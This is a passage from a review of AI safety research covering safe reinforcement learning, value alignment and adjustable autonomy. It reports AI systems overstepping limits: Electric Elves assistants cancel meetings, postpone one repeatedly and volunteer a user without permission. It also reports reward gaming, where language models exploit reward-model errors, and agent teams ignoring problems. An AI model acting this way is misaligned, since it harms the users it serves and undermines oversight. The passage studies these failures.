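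In 2018 Spencer Richards, Berkenkamp and Andreas Krause trained a neural network to represent L itself. In the same year Yinlam Chow and colleagues used Lyapunov functions for a different purpose, to keep an agent within a safety budget, such as an average of at most 0.1 collisions per run. A budget for a whole run is difficult to enforce one action at a time. Their solution gives each state an allowance L(s) and permits only behaviour for which

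expected cost now + expected L(next state) ≤ L(s)

If the starting allowance is within the budget, adding up these inequalities shows that the expected total is too. The program calculates the allowances from an earlier policy that already stays within the budget. This guarantee is weaker than the one for the pendulum because it limits only the average, not the worst run. When neural networks estimate the quantities involved, even the average may go over budget.

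By 2025 a common approach was to train a controller and an L together, then use a separate program to search for states in which L fails to fall. These states are added to the training data, much as Gordon's agents used counterexamples to repair their plans. If the search is exhaustive and finds no such states, the result is a proof, even though no person designed L. The proof applies only to a particular region and to the mathematical model of the machine. Most published examples are small simulated systems such as pendulums and drones.

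Larger systems usually require statistical guarantees. In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) study policies that become unsafe when the system responds slightly differently than expected. "Probably approximately" normally means that the guarantee allows for a small rate of failure and for some chance that the tests were misleading. In the simplest case, an engineer runs n independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were at least ε, the chance of seeing none would be at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. To be 99% confident that fewer than one run in 1,000 fails, the engineer needs 4,603 tests without a failure. The policy must stay fixed throughout, and the tests must resemble the conditions of real use. An agent that keeps learning has Gordon's problem again, because it would need new tests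 after each change.

### Logic-based learning after 2002

In February 2021, Nandi Schoots presented a more careful assessment of the argument for logic at an AAAI workshop on AI safety. She and her co-authors compared inductive logic programming with deep learning, which uses large neural networks, according to *Nandi Schoots’ paper on the safety properties of inductive logic programming* (2021), a news item from the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted Artificial Intelligence.

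The study found several advantages in logic-based learning. A designer can add a safety requirement to the background knowledge, and a suitable learner will then produce only rules that are consistent with it. Checking the finished rules against a new requirement is often easy, although it can be very slow in the worst case. People can also correct a program by adding or deleting a rule, whereas nobody can reliably edit one belief in a neural network. The study also cites an experiment with 16 people, in which reading a learned program helped them apply a concept they had not been able to work out themselves.

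The study also found a weakness consistent with the blackbox result. Renaming the terms in the examples doesn't change what the program learns, but changing a single example from positive to negative can change the learned rules completely. An agent that learns from a few examples at a time is especially vulnerable to this.

The greater limitation is that the method works best when the data already consist of neat symbols, such as parcels, cities and planes, and performs much worse than neural networks on almost everything else. Schoots and her co-authors noted that it has only about 130 listed researchers worldwide, compared with about 420 at a single deep learning laboratory, so its potential may be greater than its record suggests. Still, the most capable agents of 2026 are built on neural networks, and the symposium paper's advice to avoid such methods has had little influence on these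 agents.

The study suggested a more modest role for logic-based learners. People who can't state a safety rule exactly can often give examples of safe and unsafe behaviour. A logic-based learner could turn such examples into a readable rule, which people would check and correct before giving it to another kind of learner.

Logical rules can also guide reinforcement learning directly. AIhub's *Safe reinforcement learning via probabilistic logic shields* (2023) describes a method that defines safety in logic but allows for uncertainty about what the agent perceives. It multiplies the learner's probability of choosing each action by the probability that the action is safe, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a self-driving car's learned policy would accelerate with probability 0.6 and brake with probability 0.4. Braking is safe, and accelerating is safe only if nobody is in the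 road. The probability of accelerating falls to 13% if the car estimates a 90% chance that someone is in the road, and to 57% if it estimates a 10% chance.

This approach combines the readable rules that one side wanted in 2002 with the restricted choices that the other side wanted. It is less strict than Perkins and Barto's method, because the car may still accelerate towards something that is probably a pedestrian about one time in eight, unless training makes that rarer. It also depends on the car's perception, so the rule about pedestrians has no effect if the camera misses a pedestrian completely.

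## When can people rely on an agent, or on many agents at once?

An agent whose actions are limited, as in Perkins and Barto's work, still has choices to make. A car that always avoids collisions, for example, may drive in a way that makes its passenger sick. Shapiro and Shachter (2002), in *User-Agent Value Alignment*, asked when a user can trust an agent to choose as the user would want. Two other symposium papers concern agents that sometimes need a person's decision and agents that affect one another.

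### Delegating to a machine that perceives different things

In economics, the principal-agent problem arises when one person, the principal, delegates a task to another, the agent, who has different aims. For example, a shop owner wants customers to come back, but a salesperson on commission wants sales today. The owner can't listen to every conversation, so the usual remedy is an incentive, such as a bonus for repeat customers.

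Shapiro and Shachter treated the user as the principal and the machine as the agent, which adds a complication because the two describe the world in different terms. A passenger cares about feeling well, but a car may measure only speeds and distances. Rewarding the car for comfort achieves nothing if it can't detect comfort. According to SERC's *Daniel Shapiro*, Shapiro had a doctorate in management science from Stanford and a master's degree in AI from MIT, which gave him the background to combine the two fields.

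A machine is easier to deal with than an employee in one respect, because a designer can write the machine's reward, while the shop owner has to work around what the salesperson already wants. The hard part is writing a reward that reflects the user's values but depends only on what the machine can perceive.

### Two kinds of alignment

The 2002 paper identifies necessary conditions for trust and proves that designers can always create them. Shapiro had worked out the result by 2001, and *Adaptive Interfaces for Value-Driven Agents* (Shapiro and Gervasio, 2003) summarises it using two definitions. Both definitions refer to the user's utility, a number that measures how much the user values an outcome.

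- Structural value alignment means that the agent can affect the user's utility only through features that also count in the agent's reward.
- Functional value alignment means that the agent always chooses the action the user prefers.

Let x stand for the features in the agent's reward, y for the features the user cares about, and a for the agent's action. Structural alignment is then a statement about probabilities:

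P(y | x, a) = P(y | x)

In words, if we know x, learning which action the agent took tells us nothing more about y. The designers then set the reward for each x to the utility the user can expect in that situation, R(x) = E[U(y) | x]. Averaging over everything the agent might perceive after action a gives

E[R(x) | a] = E[U(y) | a]

The two sides are equal for every action, so the action that earns the agent the most reward is also best for the user.

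Suppose a passenger gains 10 from arriving on time and loses 8 from feeling sick. The car can't detect sickness, but it can tell whether it drove roughly. If the passenger feels sick on half of all rough rides and a tenth of smooth ones, sickness lowers the passenger's total by an average of 4 on a rough ride and 0.8 on a smooth one. The designers would therefore use these averages in the car's rewards.

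| What the car perceives | Reward |
|---|---|
| On time, smooth ride | 9.2 |
| On time, rough ride | 6 |
| Late, smooth ride | −0.8 |
| Late, rough ride | −4 |

Weaving through traffic is always rough and gets the passenger there on time in 90% of trips, so its expected reward is 5. Staying in lane is smooth and gets the passenger there on time in 70% of trips, so its expected reward is 6.2. The car therefore stays in lane, as the passenger would want. If its reward depended only on punctuality, it would weave.

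The example changes if a hilly road makes the passenger sick even when the car drives smoothly. The choice of road then affects the passenger in a way that the reward leaves out, so structural alignment fails and the table's value for the hilly road is too high. The designers have to let the car detect hills and add them to the table.

This is always possible, because x can include everything the agent observes and does. The action is then part of x and can't reveal anything beyond it, so the condition holds. But this may be impractical. A car with 20 yes-or-no sensors can be in 2²⁰ situations, or about a million, and somebody would have to find out how much the passenger values each one. Shapiro and Gervasio acknowledged that the task becomes very large unless designers find a few good substitutes for what the user cares about, the way rough driving stood in for sickness.

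### What the guarantee covers

Shapiro and Gervasio called the result the "be all you can be" guarantee. An aligned agent will do everything it can to maximise the user's utility, and the user knows this before the agent starts to learn. The guarantee covers the agent's aim rather than its ability, so an aligned car may still drive poorly.

The 2002 paper also offers several distinctions for ranking agents by how well the user can expect them to behave. If two agents are aligned with the same user, and one can perceive and do everything the other can and more, the more capable agent's best behaviour is at least as good for the user as the other's. This doesn't hold without alignment. A car whose only goal is punctuality may become worse for its passenger as it gets better at weaving through traffic.

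The proof assumes that the user has consistent values, that the designers can measure them and estimate how often rough driving causes sickness, and that neither the values nor the rate of sickness changes. If a new passenger is more prone to sickness, the car will keep maximising a reward that doesn't fit that passenger.

An experiment by Shapiro and colleagues shows how easily a reward can leave out something people would presumably want, such as avoiding a crash. They trained a simulated car on a three-lane freeway with several hundred other cars, using the same driving program with four different rewards. The "goldfish driver" lost reward whenever it sped up, slowed down or changed lanes, as if it had a fishbowl in the car. Of the four drivers, it cut off other cars least often, as intended. But it also drove closest to the car in front, apparently because a driver who avoids changing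 speed tends to get close to slower traffic.

A "reckless driver" agent earned reward for near misses, but the program kept it from running into the car ahead. Emergency braking took priority over any learned choice, and in the simulation it always worked instantly. The researchers therefore relied on fixed limits as well as the agent's values.

Their later work was about finding out what users want. Shapiro and Gervasio planned to combine the driving agent with programs that learn from people's choices. One such program, INCA, helped schedule responses to hazardous material spills. It showed the user several schedules and used each choice to adjust the weights it applied in judging the next set. A 2004 paper, apparently the one listed as "Communicating Values to Autonomous Agents" in AAAI's *Interaction between Humans and Autonomous Systems over Extended Operation*, treats the perceived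 risk of autonomous systems as a failure of communication. In this view, the agent may need a better account of the user's interests rather than better skills.

### Value alignment as researchers use the term today

The current meaning of "value alignment" is close to the 2002 meaning but broader. *Value Alignment* (Hu, 2026), a set of lecture slides for a Stanford course, defines it as the problem of designing AI agents that do what we really want, which could mean what we intend, what we prefer or what is in our best interest. Hu also considers people other than the user, and whether an aligned agent should do what is morally right. Shapiro and Shachter were concerned with a single user's values, so by their standard a car that sped past a school because its passenger was in a hurry could be perfectly aligned.

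*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) notes that computer scientists have neglected the third parties an agent deals with, while the law of agency covers them explicitly. For instance, a business that receives an order from a shopping agent needs to know who the agent is buying for.

Later researchers returned to the 2002 paper's economic comparison, although the shared name doesn't show that they took the idea from it. *Incomplete Contracts* (2018), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, compares a reward function to an employment contract. Designers want the reward to be right in every situation but can only think of some situations in advance, just as no contract covers everything that might happen at work.

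Stańczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, apply this to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers often show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. They then train a second model to give each answer a score r, so that the predicted chance of people preferring answer 1 to answer 2 is

exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

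An answer that scores one point higher than another has a predicted chance of about 73% of being preferred. The scores then serve as the reward for training the language model. They cover an unlimited range of answers that nobody has judged, and the language model may exploit their errors. For example, it may learn to write long answers because they score well, even if they don't help the user.

This work is consistent with Shapiro and Shachter's proof. Their reward based on everything the agent observes and does is, in effect, a complete contract. The later researchers argue only that no one could write such a contract for a complex system. Stańczak and colleagues suggest looking to the institutions that help people cope with incomplete contracts, including social norms, markets and law.

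LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that even a correct objective would not be enough. People might still be unable to check what the system was doing, or the system might serve one group at the expense of another. A predictive policing system can suit the police department that bought it and harm the communities it sends officers to, which have little power to correct it. LaCroix concludes that alignment is mainly a matter of governance, which includes deciding whose interests count and how affected people can object. This fills a gap in the 2002 account, though engineers still need a technical way to implement these decisions.

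People can also trust an agent with some decisions and not others. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) treats delegation as a decision that depends on how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match the principal's and what problems it can reach. Trusting an agent with whatever decision comes up requires near-perfect alignment. For a single task, the principal can weigh the misalignment against what the agent does better. For example, you might let an assistant move a lunch appointment but not resign from your job for you.

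### When to hand a decision back

Paul Scerri, David Pynadath and Milind Tambe, of the University of Southern California, wanted agents to make such judgments case by case. In their symposium paper on adjustable autonomy, an agent can pass a decision to a person and later take it back. Miller and colleagues had a simpler policy for their in-car assistant and left every driving decision to the driver. Leaving decisions to a person works when that person is present and paying attention, but a user stuck in traffic may not answer a question about a meeting that starts in five minutes.

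Earlier systems usually transferred control only once. The agent either decided alone or asked the user and waited for an answer, which could also leave colleagues waiting at a meeting. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe replaced this with a sequence of steps, such as asking the user, postponing the meeting to gain time and finally deciding without an answer.

A small example shows why a sequence can be better. Suppose the user's decision is worth 10 and the agent's is worth 6. The user has a 70% chance of replying within ten minutes, and waiting that long subtracts 1 from the decision's value. The agent can then postpone the meeting, which subtracts another 0.5 and gives a user who hasn't replied a 50% chance of replying in the extra time.

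| Strategy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Decide at once | 6 |
| Ask, then decide after ten minutes | 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 5 = 7.8 |
| Ask, postpone if there is no reply, then decide | 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × (0.5 × 8.5 + 0.5 × 4.5) = 8.25 |

The extra time raises the expected value of the decision from 6 to 8. Postponing is worthwhile here, but it would not be if the losses from waiting exceeded that gain of 2.

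The researchers used a Markov decision process to find the best sequence. This is a model with a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. The probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so anything important about the past, such as earlier postponements, must be part of the state. The value of a state s is

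V(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]

where the sum covers every possible next state s′. A program can start from the final states and work backwards to find the best action in each one. The result is a complete plan that tells the agent what to do whether or not the user replies.

### A trial in a research group

Tambe's group tested the approach on its own members. In a system called Electric Elves, each person had a software assistant that could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user to give a talk.

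The first version learned rules from its user's past answers about what to do and when to ask. If the user did not reply in time, the assistant acted on its own. It made some memorable mistakes:

- One assistant cancelled its user's meeting with the director of the division.
- Another cancelled the group's weekly meeting when its user failed to respond.
- A third postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
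- A fourth volunteered its user for a presentation that he didn't want to give.

Some of these errors came from generalising too much from a few examples, as the blackbox planner may have done. The repeated postponements happened instead because the assistant didn't account for the nuisance to everyone else, even though it applied its rule correctly each time.

The Markov decision process included penalties for such effects, including the burden on the team of changing a meeting. The designers set a very high penalty for volunteering someone by mistake, so the assistants stopped volunteering people without permission. The three researchers reported in a longer journal article later in 2002 that the serious errors did not recur. The remaining mistakes were usually minor, such as asking the user a few minutes earlier than necessary.

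Between June and December 2000, the assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings. Some users had fewer than 20 and others more than 250. For most users, about half of the meetings were delayed. The assistants usually made at least half of those changes on their own, though people still stepped in often.

This is some of the best practical evidence in the symposium volume, because real people relied on the system for months. But the users were a small group that included its designers, who understood its faults and could forgive them. The trial also didn't compare the two versions under the same conditions. Much of the improvement depended on the designers setting sensible penalties for mistakes, which is again the problem of telling an agent what people value.

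### When each agent improves and the system doesn't

The assistant that kept postponing a meeting did well by its own measure but badly for the group. Jensen and Lesser (2002), in *Social Pathologies of Adaptive Agents*, argued that this kind of problem can arise even when every agent learns successfully. Designers often assume that if one or more agents improve while the others perform the same, the whole system will improve. Jensen and Lesser called this the local improvement assumption. It is obviously true if the system's performance is the sum of the agents' performances.

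The weak point is the condition that the other agents stay the same. Jensen and Lesser described ten agents sharing a processor with a capacity of 100 units. Switching between agents uses 2 units per agent, which leaves 80 units for useful work. Each agent needs 8, so the processor is exactly full. If an eleventh agent joins, switching takes 22 units, and only 78 remain for work that needs 88.

If the agents share those 78 units equally, each gets about 7.1. The newcomer has gained 7.1 units, so joining made sense for it. The other ten have lost about 0.9 each, or 9.1 in total, and the system is 2 units worse off.

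This is a tragedy of the commons, one of four social pathologies in the paper.

| Pathology | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tragedy of the commons | An agent gains by using more of a shared resource, which then serves the others less well | Diners who split the bill equally all order expensive meals |
| Lock-in | Agents gain by conforming, so the group loses diversity or settles on a poor method | Computers with the same operating system are open to the same virus |
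| Cycling | A change by one agent prompts changes by others, and nobody ends up better off | Two countries keep building weapons without becoming safer |
| Blocking | An agent occupies a role and keeps out others, although a different arrangement would work better | One species fills a niche into which another might have moved |

Jensen and Lesser suggested using prices to reduce the overuse of shared resources. If the eleventh agent had to pay for the 9.1 units the others lost because of it, it would stay away unless its work was unusually valuable. Prices don't solve every problem in the table. For example, charging for processor time would not stop agents from all adopting the same flawed method.

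Jensen and Lesser call a system safe if it can guarantee the local improvement assumption. One way to do this is to make the agents independent, so that none can affect another's performance. But they acknowledge that this would also remove the benefits of interaction, which are the reason for having several agents. For instance, agents that post their findings in a shared database help one another by doing their own work well. Jensen and Lesser offer no general way to keep the helpful effects and exclude the harmful ones, and they advise designers to watch for pathologies. Their examples are hypothetical or come from earlier research, so the paper doesn't show how often learning agents run into these problems.

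The tragedy of the commons also shows a limit of Shapiro and Shachter's guarantee. An agent that is perfectly aligned with one user will take as much of a shared resource as that user would like, so a group of such agents can leave all their users worse off. Using a single agent for everybody would avoid the competition, but somebody would have to decide how it should weigh different users' wishes.

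*Aligning AI Teams*, by Srinivasan and colleagues, compares single agents with teams on software and consulting tasks and investigates why the teams could act less safely. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, as when ten people see a broken streetlight and each assumes that someone else has reported it. Agents in teams made fewer checks and were more likely to ignore a problem or pass it on. This doesn't fit neatly into any of Jensen and Lesser's four categories, because the agents weren't competing for anything.
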